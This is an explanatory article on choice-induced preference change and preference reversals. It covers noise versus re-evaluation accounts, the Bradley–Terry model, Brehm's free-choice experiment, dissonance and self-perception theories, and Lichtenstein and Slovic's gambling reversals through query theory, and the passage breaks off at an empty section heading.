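# Choice-induced preference change: whether preference reversals are noise or re-evaluation during the decision

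## What a preference reversal is and two ways to explain it

Choice-induced preference change is a change in how much someone values options that comes from choosing between them. Psychologists have studied it since 1956, mostly with small goods such as snacks, and still disagree about how to explain it. Much of the disagreement is about preference reversals, which are common. A preference reversal is a choice that contradicts the preference implied by the same person's earlier rating, price or choice.

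Suppose a woman rates snacks one at a time on a scale from 0 to 100, giving a chocolate bar 70 and an orange 62. Half an hour later, an experimenter shows her the two side by side and asks which she prefers, and she chooses the orange. She may still like the chocolate better and have chosen the orange by mistake, or she may have reconsidered when she saw them together and found that she wanted the orange.

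Such choices are not rare. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, by Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people stated how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks, from $0 to $3, and then made 210 choices between pairs. They had some reason to choose carefully, because they would get to eat the snack they had picked on one randomly drawn trial. They chose the snack with the higher stated value only 64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

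Researchers also use the word "reversal" in other ways. In economics, it usually means that a person's ranking of options changes with how the question is asked. For example, when shown one lottery with a good chance of a modest prize and another with a slim chance of a large prize, many people choose the safer lottery but put a higher price on the riskier one. "Reversal" can also mean that a person answers the same question differently on two occasions, such as choosing an orange over chocolate now and the chocolate over the orange twenty minutes later.

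These cases differ in what changes between the two answers. When someone answers the same question differently, only time has passed, while with the lotteries, the method of asking has changed. Both change when a choice goes against an earlier rating. The woman rated the snacks first and chose later, and she rated each snack alone but chose between them together. Either difference could have caused the reversal.

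### What experimenters measure

The standard measure of preference change is the spreading of alternatives. Lee and Coricelli (2020), in *An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making*, define it as the rise in the chosen item's rating minus the rise in the rejected item's rating. Say the woman rates both snacks again after her choice, and now gives the orange 71 and the chocolate 66. The orange has gone up by 9 and the chocolate has gone down by 4, so

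spreading = (71 − 62) − (66 − 70) = 9 + 4 = 13.

A positive number means the ratings moved in favour of what she chose. On a single trial, the number can also be negative.

Experimenters also collect measurements that capture what ratings and choices leave out. In *Trading mental effort for confidence in the metacognitive control of value-based decision-making*, Lee and Daunizeau (2021) had 41 people rate 148 foods, choose between pairs of them, and rate them all again, a design called the free-choice paradigm. For each rating, participants also stretched a bar around their mark on the scale to cover every value that seemed compatible with how they felt. The share of the scale left uncovered is the value certainty, which is how sure a person is of the value they give to a single item. After each choice, participants reported their choice confidence, or how sure they were that they had picked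 the better option for themselves. The computer recorded response time, measured from when the pair appeared to when the participant pressed a key.

These measurements are related in sensible ways. In Lee and Coricelli's data, people were more confident and chose faster when the two ratings were further apart. They were also more confident when they had been more certain of both ratings. Certainty had no clear effect on speed in that data, although Lee and Daunizeau did find one.

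The usual check on how far a single rating can be trusted is test–retest reliability, the correlation between two measurements of the same thing on different occasions. Lee and Daunizeau report 0.88 for value ratings and only 0.37 for certainty ratings. Even a reliability of 0.88 leaves enough error to matter when two ratings are close. Suppose that values never change, so that all the disagreement between the two sessions is error, and that a person's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. Then 12% of the variance is error, which gives each rating an error of about 9 points and the gap between two ratings an error of about 12, more than the woman's gap of 8. But the dispute is about whether values change, and the same 0.88 could reflect either steady values measured with error or accurately measured values that had changed a little.

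### Fixed values and noise

On the noise account, the woman has one fixed value for each snack, and reversals happen because she measures or compares those values imperfectly. The usual formal version is a random utility model. Write uA and uB for the fixed values of options A and B. At each comparison a random error joins each value, and the larger sum wins. She chooses A when

uA + eA > uB + eB.

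Turning this into a probability requires assuming a distribution for the errors. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020) follows common practice and assumes they are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that approximates Gaussian noise and makes the algebra much easier.

Let d stand for uA − uB. Option A wins whenever eB falls below eA + d. A Gumbel error of unit scale falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)), and its density at x is exp(−x) · exp(−exp(−x)). So take one possible value x of eA, multiply its density by the chance that eB falls below x + d, and integrate over every x:

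P(A over B) = ∫ exp(−x) · exp(−exp(−x) · (1 + exp(−d))) dx.

Now substitute t = exp(−x). What remains is the integral of exp(−t · (1 + exp(−d))) from zero to infinity, which equals 1/(1 + exp(−d)). Hence

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(uA − uB))).

This is called the Bradley–Terry rule, after a 1952 paper. Gaussian errors lead to a rule that Thurstone published in 1927, which behaves in much the same way. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, if the chocolate's fixed value exceeds the orange's by 1, the woman picks the chocolate with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. She reverses herself the other 27% of the time, with no change in what she values. If the gap is only 0.2, she takes the orange 45% of the time, and if it is 3, she does so about 5% of the time.

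The choice probabilities here depend only on the difference between the values, so adding ten to both leaves them unchanged. Cattelan (2012) points out in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that two people can therefore make identical choices throughout even if one likes every option and the other dislikes them all.

The algebra doesn't specify what the error is. In Cattelan's running example, 303 students in Vienna said at which foreign university they would rather spend a semester. Between London and Paris, 186 preferred London, 91 preferred Paris and 26 had no preference. Thurstone's rule, fitted to all the comparisons, gives a probability of 0.66 that London is preferred to Paris. That could be because each student wavers, or because the students have firm preferences that differ. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) allows the randomness to lie either in one individual's assessment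 or in differences between people that the researcher does not observe.

But one person's values can differ across 303 occasions, just as values can differ across 303 people. The Bradley–Terry rule may therefore fit her choices well even if her values have shifted between occasions. A good fit is thus weak evidence for the noise account, which also requires uA and uB to stay fixed. This matters in practice because developers use the same rule to fine-tune language models on human feedback, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes.

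A random utility model of this kind doesn't include decision time, so it cannot explain why people take longer to choose between some pairs of options than others. Drift-diffusion models can explain this, because in them noisy evidence about fixed values accumulates over time until it reaches a bound and triggers the choice. When the values are close, the evidence builds slowly and the noise has more time to carry it to the wrong bound.

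### Values that move during the choice

In the re-evaluation account, by contrast, the first rating reflects a quick, automatic estimate of an item's value. Lee and Daunizeau assume that this estimate is uncertain and leaves out anything that takes effort to recall or work out. The woman's 70 for the chocolate is then the middle of a range, say from 55 to 85. Her 62 for the orange is the middle of another range, and the two overlap so much that she hardly knows which she prefers.

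So she thinks about it. Thinking narrows both ranges, and it also moves their midpoints. She cannot predict which way they will move, since that depends on considerations she has not yet brought to mind. If the orange climbs from 62 to 69 while the chocolate slips from 70 to 67, she takes the orange. Her choice contradicts her rating, but it is no error: it reports accurately what she values by the time she chooses. (Lee and Daunizeau's metacognitive control model adds a rule for how long she should go on thinking.)

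A value might move in this way when a choice draws attention to a different attribute. Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, give the example of a person who has rated a chocolate bar and an orange highly, mainly for taste. When choosing between them, the person can't separate them by taste, so they consider healthiness and pick the orange. When the same person later rates each snack separately, healthiness may still carry extra weight. Zylberberg and colleagues describe a similar case in which seeing French fries may alert people to a craving for salt that then affects their later choices too.

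### Where the predictions differ

Suppose the woman is asked the same question twice. If her values are fixed and each comparison adds a new error, her two answers are independent. With a gap of 1, she gives the same answer both times with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 0.61, however many trials separate them. If deliberation has changed her values, the new values should still be there a moment later but may have drifted by the end of the hour, so her answers should agree more often when the question is repeated soon.

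Zylberberg and colleagues could check this because 60 of the pairs in their data appeared twice. People were more likely to repeat their answer when the two presentations were closer together. This is a problem for the view that values are fixed and the noise is independent on each trial, but less of a problem for noise in general, since errors that linger from one trial to the next would produce the same pattern. Zylberberg and colleagues also reproduce their results with a model in which the noise is correlated over time. They treat this noise as a stand-in for slow changes in what a person wants, so the disagreement over whether to call it noise is partly about wording.

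On the re-evaluation account, later ratings should favour the chosen item because they reflect the revised values. But fixed values can produce the same result. Suppose the woman's true values were always 68 for the orange and 66 for the chocolate, and her first ratings of 62 and 70 were inaccurate. She chooses the orange because she likes it more, and her second ratings happen to match her true values. The spreading of alternatives is (68 − 62) − (66 − 70) = 10, even though her preferences have not changed.

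Lee and Daunizeau try to sort reversals using the later ratings. They count a choice as a change of mind when it contradicts the first ratings and agrees with the later ones, and as an error when it contradicts both. Changes of mind made up about 14.5% of choices, 2.3 percentage points more than errors. But a choice can count as a change of mind even when the person's values stayed the same, as it would for the woman whose true values were always 68 and 66. The small excess over errors would also appear with fixed values if people make fewer slips when choosing than when rating.

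A better test compares how well the earlier and later ratings predict the choices. If values are fixed and both rating sessions carry the same amount of error, the two sets should predict equally well. In Lee and Daunizeau's data, however, the first ratings predicted choices with 68% accuracy, and the later ratings were 7 percentage points more accurate. A defender of fixed values can reply that people rate more precisely the second time because they have seen all the foods and got used to the scale. That is possible, but it is an additional assumption that needs its own evidence. *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose* (2020), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, concludes that preference change comes at least partly from people refining their values during difficult choices.

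Reversals are most common in close pairs, but these pairs provide little evidence for one explanation over the other. In the data that Lee and Pezzulo pooled from 457 people, choices agreed with the ratings 93% of the time when the ratings were far apart and 76% of the time when they were close. The median choice took 2.2 seconds for close pairs and 2.0 seconds for the others. The average spreading was 0.08 for close pairs and −0.02 for the others, on a scale where the typical gap between two ratings was 0.21. Both explanations fit these results. On the re-evaluation account, people think harder about close pairs, and a small shift is enough to reverse the order. On the noise account, errors determine more choices when the gap is small, and some spreading appears when a choice reveals an error in the first ratings.

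### Why one reversal cannot decide

The woman rated the orange 62 and the chocolate 70, chose the orange, and then rated them 71 and 66. She may have always slightly preferred the orange and rated both snacks inaccurately at first, or she may have preferred the chocolate until she thought about her health. Both explanations fit all four ratings. Timing her choice would not help much, since both predict a slow choice when two options are close. Telling them apart requires many choices, and comparisons in which fixed values would produce a pattern that changing values would not, or the reverse.

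Even good evidence that her values had changed would not show when they changed. Lee and Hare (2023), in *Value certainty and choice confidence are multidimensional constructs that guide decision-making*, place the change during deliberation, although experimenters compute it from ratings taken before and after the choice. They point out that greater spreading goes with faster and more confident choices, as if the choice had become easier during deliberation. But Lee and Pezzulo also found that greater spreading went with faster choices when they simulated choices using an ordinary drift-diffusion model with fixed values. Zylberberg and colleagues lean towards a change during deliberation, but concede that they cannot rule out a change after the decision. Psychologists first explained the effect as a change after the decision, when a free-choice experiment brought it to their attention in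 1956.

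## Choosing seems to change liking, 1956–2009

At the University of Minnesota, Jack Brehm, a doctoral student of the psychologist Leon Festinger, ran the first free-choice experiment to test Festinger's new theory about what happens after people decide. *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (Brehm, 1956) describes 225 women, mostly second-year students, though later accounts sometimes call them housewives. Brehm told each woman she would be doing paid consumer research and showed her eight goods worth about $15 to $30: a coffee-maker, a sandwich grill, a toaster, a desk lamp, a stopwatch, a portable radio, an art book and a silk-screen print. She rated each one by marking a line, which Brehm scored from 1 (not at all desirable) to 8 (extremely desirable).

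Each woman could keep one of two goods as payment. Brehm told her the pair was random, but he had picked it based on her ratings. One good was always one she had rated fairly high, at about 5 to 7. She had rated the other half a point to a point and a half lower in a close pair, and two or three points lower in a distant pair. He boxed the good she chose, tied it with string and put it with her belongings, so that she would believe it was hers. Thirty other women received a good as a gift, without choosing.

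Each woman then read short "research reports" on four of the products, which mixed good points with bad. For about half of those who had chosen, the reports covered the two goods in their pair. Finally, with everything out of sight, she rated all eight goods again, on separate sheets to make it harder to copy her first answers. (Nobody got to keep anything, and two or three women resented it.)

Someone who gives a very high rating will tend to give a lower one the next time, whatever happens in between. Brehm estimated this drift from the goods that had played no part in a choice, and subtracted it. These are the corrected changes for women who chose the good they had rated higher:

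| Group | Women | Chosen or given good | Rejected good | Spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pair, no reports on it | 27 | +0.26 | −0.66 | 0.92 |
| Distant pair, no reports on it | 33 | +0.38 | −0.24 | 0.62 |
| Close pair, with reports | 27 | +0.38 | −0.41 | 0.79 |
| Distant pair, with reports | 30 | +0.11 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Gift, with a report | 30 | 0.00 | – | – |

Ratings spread further apart in close pairs than in distant ones, as Brehm had expected, but the difference was statistically significant only among women who had read about their pair. He took the gift result to mean that owning something doesn't raise its value unless you chose it. That conclusion depends heavily on the correction, because the raw ratings of the gifts fell by 0.40.

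Another 30 women had accidentally chosen between two similar goods, such as the toaster and the grill. Brehm used their results to test whether the changes came from the difficulty of deciding, which people feel before they choose, rather than from something that happens afterwards. Among women with close pairs, 88% of those choosing between similar goods reported some conflict, compared with 63% of the rest. Yet only 27% of those choosing between similar goods shifted their ratings in favour of their choice, compared with 59% of the rest. That counts against difficulty as the cause, though the 27% represents only three of the 11 women whose pair was both close and similar.

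### Dissonance: discomfort after the choice

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Festinger (1962) starts from the idea that people try to make the things they know fit together. The woman who chose the orange over the chocolate bar knows that chocolate tastes better to her and that oranges are a nuisance to peel, and neither fits with her choice. Festinger called this misfit dissonance and compared it to hunger, because it is unpleasant and drives people to get rid of it. She can't undo the choice, so she comes to like the orange more and the chocolate less, perhaps by deciding that the chocolate was not so good after all or by dwelling on how fresh the orange is.

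*A Review of Studies on the Neurocognitive Mechanism of Choice-Induced Judgment Change* (Cho, 2024) describes how the theory calculates the dissonance a choice creates. The number of considerations that clash with the choice is divided by the number of all relevant considerations, with each weighted by importance. If five equally important considerations favour the orange and four favour the chocolate, choosing the orange gives 4/9, or 0.44. If eight favour the orange and one favours the chocolate, it gives 1/9, or 0.11. The theory therefore predicts that ratings will spread further apart after a choice between similarly liked options. It also predicts less spread when the options share many features, because a shared feature doesn't count against choosing either one.

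Festinger placed the change firmly after the decision, and an experiment by his Stanford colleague Jon Jecker supported him. Jecker asked high school girls to rate 12 hit records and then choose one of two they had rated moderately attractive. All of them knew there was a slight chance of getting both. One group rated the records again before learning the outcome, another after receiving both records, and another after receiving only the one they had chosen. Only the ratings of the girls who had received a single record changed systematically.

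This result fits poorly with both explanations now in dispute. All the girls had made the same kind of choice, so if they had revised their values while deciding, the revision should have appeared in every group. So should any spreading caused by errors in the first ratings. But Festinger's short account includes neither the group sizes nor a significance test, so it is hard to know how strong this evidence is.

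### Self-perception: reading a liking off a choice

Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s that people work out their own attitudes much as they work out other people's, by observing behavior. On this view the woman feels no discomfort. When the experimenter asks her to rate the orange again, she has no exact value in her head, but she remembers taking it, concludes that she must like it, and marks it higher. Cho points out that this puts the change at the second rating, later than Festinger placed it.

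The two theories often predict the same behaviour. In another experiment, Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do a dull hour-long task, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next student that it had been fun. The students paid $1 later rated the task more favourably. Festinger's explanation is that $1 was too little to justify the lie, so these students removed the dissonance by coming to like the task more. Bem's is that a student paid $20 can explain the lie by the money, while a student paid $1 infers from what she said that she meant it.

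*Dissonance and self perception* proposes that dissonance explains attitude change when people act against their attitudes, and that self-perception explains it when they act within the range of what they already accept. In the supporting experiment, people who could blame their discomfort on something else did not change their attitudes after acting against them, which suggests that discomfort contributes to the change in such cases. It's less clear which explanation applies to a free choice between two snacks you like, because taking either one is acceptable to you but also means giving up the other.

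Both theories predict a larger change when the two options are rated closely. Festinger's theory predicts this because the rejected option has more in its favour. Bem's predicts it because the woman learns something new by choosing between snacks she rated 70 and 62, but not by choosing a 70 over a 40.

Dissonance theory and Bem's theory differ a little in what they predict when confidence is low. Under dissonance theory, someone who doubts her choice should feel more dissonance, so spreading should shrink as choice confidence rises. In *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose*, Lee and Daunizeau add that dissonance should be strongest when a person is certain that two options are equally good, so spreading should grow with value certainty. They admit that nobody had derived this from the theory before, and a defender of dissonance could reject it. Bem's theory predicts that spreading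 should shrink with value certainty, because people have most reason to consult their behaviour when their feelings are unclear. Its prediction for choice confidence is hard to determine, because a hesitant choice is poor evidence of liking, but a person who hesitates also has less other evidence to use.

### Without memory

Both theories seem to require that people remember their choice. Someone who has forgotten a choice can't infer a liking from it or trace discomfort back to it. Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001) tested this in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction* with 12 patients whose brain damage had left them largely unable to form new conscious memories, and 12 people of similar age and education without amnesia.

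All participants ranked two sets of 15 art prints, one of paintings by Monet and one by Aboriginal artists. After naming cities for three minutes, they made six choices between two pairs of prints, each time picking the pair they would rather hang at home. In the critical choice, one pair contained the prints ranked 4th and 10th in one set, and the other contained the 6th and 12th. After naming more cities, they ranked both sets again according to how they felt "right now".

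The gap between chosen and rejected prints widened by 2.33 ranks among the patients with amnesia and 1.98 among the people without it. Prints in the other set, which nobody had chosen between, hardly changed rank. Both groups were close to chance at picking out the four prints they had chosen between. But of the prints they picked out, the people without amnesia correctly sorted 91% into chosen and rejected, while the patients sorted 44% correctly, and guessing would give 50%.

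In a second experiment, half of 32 Harvard students had to count low-pitched tones while choosing and re-ranking. Those students later recognised only 35% of the prints from the choice, compared with 67% for the students who could ignore the tones. The spread was almost the same in both groups, at 1.35 and 1.32 ranks. Lieberman and colleagues concluded that the change needs neither conscious memory of the choice nor much deliberate reasoning, and that what looks like rationalisation from outside may feel genuine to the person doing it.

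Groups this small could easily hide a moderate difference, and *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory* later reported that preferences changed only for items people correctly remembered choosing or rejecting. If the 2001 result holds, it counts most against Bem's account, since a patient who doesn't know what she chose can't infer her preferences from that choice when she ranks the prints again. It is less of a problem for the idea that preferences change early, since Lieberman and colleagues say the patients' attitudes might have shifted at the moment of choice, while the choice was still in mind.

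### Without language or much experience

Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007), in *The Origins of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested the effect in children, who presumably have less self-image to protect. Thirty four-year-olds rated stickers by matching them to six faces, ranging from a straight mouth to a big smile, until the experimenter had found sets of three stickers (A, B and C) that a child liked equally. Half the children chose between A and B, and then between the one they had turned down and C. The experimenter gave the other half either A or B, and they then chose between the remaining sticker and C. Children who had made the first choice took C 63.0% of the time, compared with 47.2% for those who hadn't.

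The same researchers tested six capuchin monkeys with M&M's of different colours, and measured how much a monkey liked each colour by how quickly it fetched one. After a monkey had chosen between colours A and B, it took a third colour, C, over the rejected one in 60.0% of trials. When the experimenter had blocked one of two openings so that the monkey could reach only one colour, the figure was 38.3%.

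More than half of that gap comes from the monkeys that had no choice, which picked the colour they had not been given more often than chance. This was unexpected. Egan and colleagues suggest that the monkeys may have thought the experimenter was keeping the better sweet for herself. The evidence that choosing lowers the value of the rejected colour is therefore the difference between 50% and 60%, in six animals.

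Egan and colleagues concluded that the process probably needs no language and little experience making decisions, and that it may be more automatic than psychologists had thought. Otherwise, they wrote, researchers would have to credit monkeys and small children with richer motives than usual. Both conclusions assume that a child who gives three stickers the same face rating likes them equally. *Do Choices Affect Preferences* later argued that such inferences from equal ratings are invalid.

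### In the brain

If people only adjust what they report to look consistent, their expected enjoyment should stay the same. In *How Choice Reveals and Shapes Expected Hedonic Outcome*, Sharot, De Martino and Dolan (2009) looked for a change in the brain's response to the options. They scanned participants, 13 of whom had usable data, while the participants imagined spending next year's holiday at each of 80 destinations, such as Greece or Thailand, and rated how happy they would be there from 1 to 6. The participants then chose between destinations in 40 pairs, about two thirds of which matched places they had rated the same, and repeated the first task for all 80 destinations.

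After the hard choices, ratings rose for the chosen places and fell for the rejected ones. After the easy choices, they did not change. The caudate nucleus is a region deep in the brain that responds to expected reward, and the difference in its activity between chosen and rejected places was larger after the choice than before. This increase tended to be larger in people whose ratings had changed more, with a correlation of 0.63. With 13 people, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation is roughly 0.12 to 0.88. The correlation also comes from the peak within a small search area, which tends to exaggerate it.

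Sharot and colleagues concluded that committing to an option changes the brain's estimate of how much pleasure it will bring. But during the first scan, before people knew they would have to choose, the caudate was already more active for the places they later chose than for equally rated places they later rejected. People probably didn't like the options equally to begin with, and the six-point scale was probably too coarse to show the difference.

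### Why distort a value after the fact?

Lee and Daunizeau later raised an evolutionary objection to dissonance. Suppose the woman takes the orange more or less on a whim. Dissonance makes her value it more, so next time she takes it with more conviction and values it more again, although she has learned nothing new about oranges. Such a mind will drift into overconfidence, and it isn't obvious why natural selection would favour it. If the habit were useful, many other species should share it. *The Phylogenetic Roots of Cognitive Dissonance* (2010) describes a version of the capuchin test with other monkeys, chimpanzees, parrots and black bears, but Lee and Daunizeau still considered the question open ten years later.

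The usual reply is that commitment helps people act. *An Action-Based Model of Cognitive-Dissonance Processes* traces the discomfort to thoughts that favour conflicting actions and so make it hard for people to do anything. On this model, resolving the conflict lets them act. Sharot and colleagues similarly speculate that without a quick update people would keep second-guessing themselves. Cho describes an experiment that gives some support to this view. People who were sitting up showed the effect, but people who were lying back, and so less ready to act, did not.

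This explains why someone might stick with a job or a house. It explains less well why people revalued holidays in Sharot and colleagues' experiment, where the choices were hypothetical and people had nothing to carry out. Also, if the change in liking serves to break a deadlock between two options, it would be most useful before the choice.

### What the experiments took for granted

In most of this work, researchers assumed that liking changes after the choice, although ratings taken before and after a choice cannot show when the change happens. Lieberman and colleagues mentioned that it might happen at the moment of choice, and Sharot and colleagues suggested that comparing two options might lead people to give new weight to features they had not properly considered. Neither experiment could test these ideas.

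The work also assumed that ratings measure liking accurately enough for any spreading to count as a change in preference. Brehm corrected for unreliable ratings. But of the 195 women who made a choice in his experiment, 48 chose the good they had rated lower, and he excluded them from the main analysis. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change through Choice*, explain that such people are commonly excluded because they seem to have no stable preference for a choice to influence. The three researchers object that this removes the people whose liking for the chosen item may be weak, which inflates the spread among those who remain. Brehm had checked whether dropping the 48 could account for his main results, and reported that it could not. Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, made the broader objection that spreading can occur even when values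 stay fixed.

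## Preferences that depend on how they are asked for, 1971–2007

Brehm and his successors compared ratings from before a choice with ratings from after it. Two psychologists at the Oregon Research Institute compared choices with prices instead. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets like this one:

| Bet | If it wins | If it loses | Expected value |
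|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of gaining $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of gaining $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

The expected value is the average result over many plays. For the long shot it is 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94, so the two bets pay almost exactly the same on average.

In the first experiment, 173 male students chose from 12 such pairs. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Lichtenstein and Slovic give results for six pairs that had no bets in common, and report that results for the other six were almost the same. The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but 127 (73%) priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% of the students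 never priced the safe bet higher after choosing the long shot.

After each choice, the students rated how strongly they preferred the bet they had chosen, from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). When they had chosen the safe bet, the average rating was 3.10 if their prices later contradicted the choice and 3.06 if their prices agreed with it, so the students were not simply indifferent between the bets.

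The kind of choice-induced preference change Brehm reported doesn't explain the result either. The students chose first and set prices afterwards. If choosing the safe bet had made them value it more, its price should have risen relative to the long shot's, and there would have been fewer reversals.

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downward. The safe bet needs only a tiny adjustment from $4, but the long shot's price has to come down from $16 to about $4, and most people stop too soon. The students' selling prices for long shots averaged $3.56 above expected value, while their prices for safe bets averaged 7 cents below it. A choice has no such starting point, because people can directly compare the two chances of winning or the two losses.

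A second experiment, with 66 students and 49 pairs of bets, supported this. The students chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger loss, but only 34% of the time when the safe bet did. The difference in losses had no such effect on prices. The size of the prizes affected prices but not choices.

In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money. They made each choice and named each price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. Eleven still sometimes reversed their preferences. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of one interview, a student had chosen the safe bet and priced it at 400 points all three times, but had priced the long shot at 500, 650 and then 550.

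Anyone with those prices can be exploited by a scheme called a money pump. The experimenter sells the 

person the long shot for 550 points, swaps it for the safe bet the person prefers, and buys the safe bet back for 400. The person has lost 150 points without playing either bet, and the experimenter can start again. Of the 11 students interviewed, six changed some of their answers after a little persuasion and three changed only after hearing about the money pump. The other two refused to change theirs, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt.

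In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with casino patrons in Las Vegas and found reversals even for bets that lose money on average. *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic's 1995 review of this research, gives the figures for one pair in which both bets had an expected value of nine 25-cent chips. Patrons chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safe bet put a higher selling price on the long shot.

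### Economists try to remove the effect

Most economic theory assumes that a person's preference between two options does not depend on how they are asked about it, an assumption Slovic calls procedure invariance. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott saw that the psychologists' results with the bets challenged this assumption, and in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) they set out to discredit those results as evidence about economics.

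Grether and Plott started from thirteen criticisms of, and possible flaws in, the earlier experiments. The students might have had too little reason to think hard, or no way to say that they were indifferent. They might have inflated their selling prices out of a habit of bargaining, or behaved oddly because they knew the experimenters were psychologists. Grether and Plott therefore paid people according to their answers, let them say they were indifferent, controlled for the order of the tasks and ran the sessions themselves, as economists. They were surprised to find that the reversals remained.

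Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel tried to eliminate the reversals in 1982 by raising the stakes, and Reilly tried putting the money on a desk in front of each participant. Reilly found somewhat fewer reversals than Grether and Plott, but still a substantial number. Slovic reports that two later teams of economists eliminated the reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent. Those markets may have helped people discover what they had wanted all along, or they may have taught people a rule for keeping their answers consistent. The disappearance of the reversals fits both explanations.

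### Circular preferences or wrong prices

Suppose a man chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $3.80 and the long shot at $7. If he values each bet at its price, his preferences are intransitive: he prefers the long shot to $5, $5 to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot. But perhaps his preferences are transitive and he priced one of the bets wrongly.

In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated these possibilities by also asking people to choose between each bet and a sum of money that lay between the two prices, such as $5 here.

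| $5 or the long shot? | $5 or the safe bet? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $5 | Intransitive preferences |
| $5 | $5 | Price of the long shot too high |
| Long shot | Safe bet | Price of the safe bet too low |
| $5 | Safe bet | Both prices wrong |

Between 40% and 50% of the responses were reversals, as usual. Only 10% of these reversals came from intransitive preferences, nearly two-thirds came from overpricing the long shot alone, and about a quarter fell in the last two rows. "Overpricing" means only that people asked for more than they would accept in a choice, not that the choice was right and the price was wrong.

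Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, caution that the experiment paid people according to which bet they had priced higher, so people had no incentive to price each bet accurately. They add that a person's preferences may be circular only for sums within a narrow range, which a single preset amount can easily miss.

Slovic and his colleagues proposed that people overprice the long shot because a feature of an option carries more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. Prices are in dollars, so people who set a price give extra weight to the dollar prize. When the researchers replaced the money with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occur without gambling. Offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, people chose the earlier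 payment 74% of the time but priced the later one higher 75% of the time. Since many reversals remained with non-cash prizes, matching units can't be the whole explanation.

### Preferences made on the spot

Slovic concluded more broadly from these results that a person asked to price a bet often has no price in mind beforehand, and puts one together from whatever the question brings to their attention. He quotes an old joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. The third umpire's view illustrates what is meant by a constructed preference.

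In their 2006 book *The Construction of Preference*, which shares its title with Slovic's article, Lichtenstein and Slovic add that people use whatever cues are available, even misleading ones. Slovic lists several methods, such as starting from a salient number and adjusting it, or considering only the most important feature.

In one experiment, people compared two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. When they chose directly, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in a value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Slovic's explanation is that people need a reason for a choice, and saving more lives is a good one, while filling in a number makes them trade lives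 against money.

If preferences are constructed, asking about them is no longer a neutral act. Slovic quotes a proposal that researchers who survey the public about the value of wetlands or clean air should think of themselves as architects and not archaeologists, because they are helping to build the answer. (The same may be true of firms that pay people to compare AI systems' answers.)

### Query theory: what comes to mind first

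In *Aspects of Endowment* (2007), Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan gave a more detailed account of how people construct a value. They proposed query theory, which is based on how memory works, to explain why people who have just received a mug usually want more money to give it up than other people would want instead of a mug.

A person who has to value the mug answers smaller questions one at a time, such as "Why would I want the mug?" and "Why would I want the money?" Someone who owns the mug begins with reasons to keep it, while someone who doesn't begins with reasons to prefer the money. Recalling the first set of reasons makes competing reasons harder to recall, so the second list is shorter and the value the person gives the mug reflects that imbalance.

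Suppose two people, one of whom owns the mug, each have three reasons in memory for wanting the mug and three for wanting the money. The owner recalls all three reasons for the mug and then only one for the money, while the other person recalls three for the money and one for the mug. They know the same things and neither has made a mistake, but the owner values the mug more. Columbia Business School's *query theory and aspect listing* gives a similar example of a choice between a $40 gift card today and a $45 card in a week. One person might first think of a book they want to read right away, while another might first think that they don't need anything now.

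To test the theory, researchers ask people to list their thoughts in the order they occur. They can then score the order by subtracting the median position of the thoughts that favour the mug from the median position of those that favour the money, doubling the difference and dividing by the total number of thoughts. If a person lists three thoughts in favour of the mug and then two in favour of the money, the medians are 2 and 4.5, and the score is 2 × 2.5/5 = 1. If the two thoughts in favour of the money came first, the score would be −1.

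Johnson and his colleagues found that owners tended to think of more reasons for keeping the mug, and to think of them earlier. But people might settle on a price first and then list thoughts that justify it, so in another experiment the researchers told people which reasons to list first. When owners began with reasons for taking the money and non-owners began with reasons for wanting the mug, the gap in their valuations largely disappeared. This is much better evidence that the order matters, although people might also take the instruction as a hint about which side the experimenter favours.

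Query theory also suggests how the woman in the snack example could reverse her preference. She might begin by thinking about what she likes about the chocolate when she rates it on its own, but about how it differs from the orange when she sees them together. Her rating and her choice would then conflict even if nothing in her memory had changed and she had made no error. Later researchers looked for such shifts directly, in how people rate the attributes of options before they choose.

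### How much noise can explain

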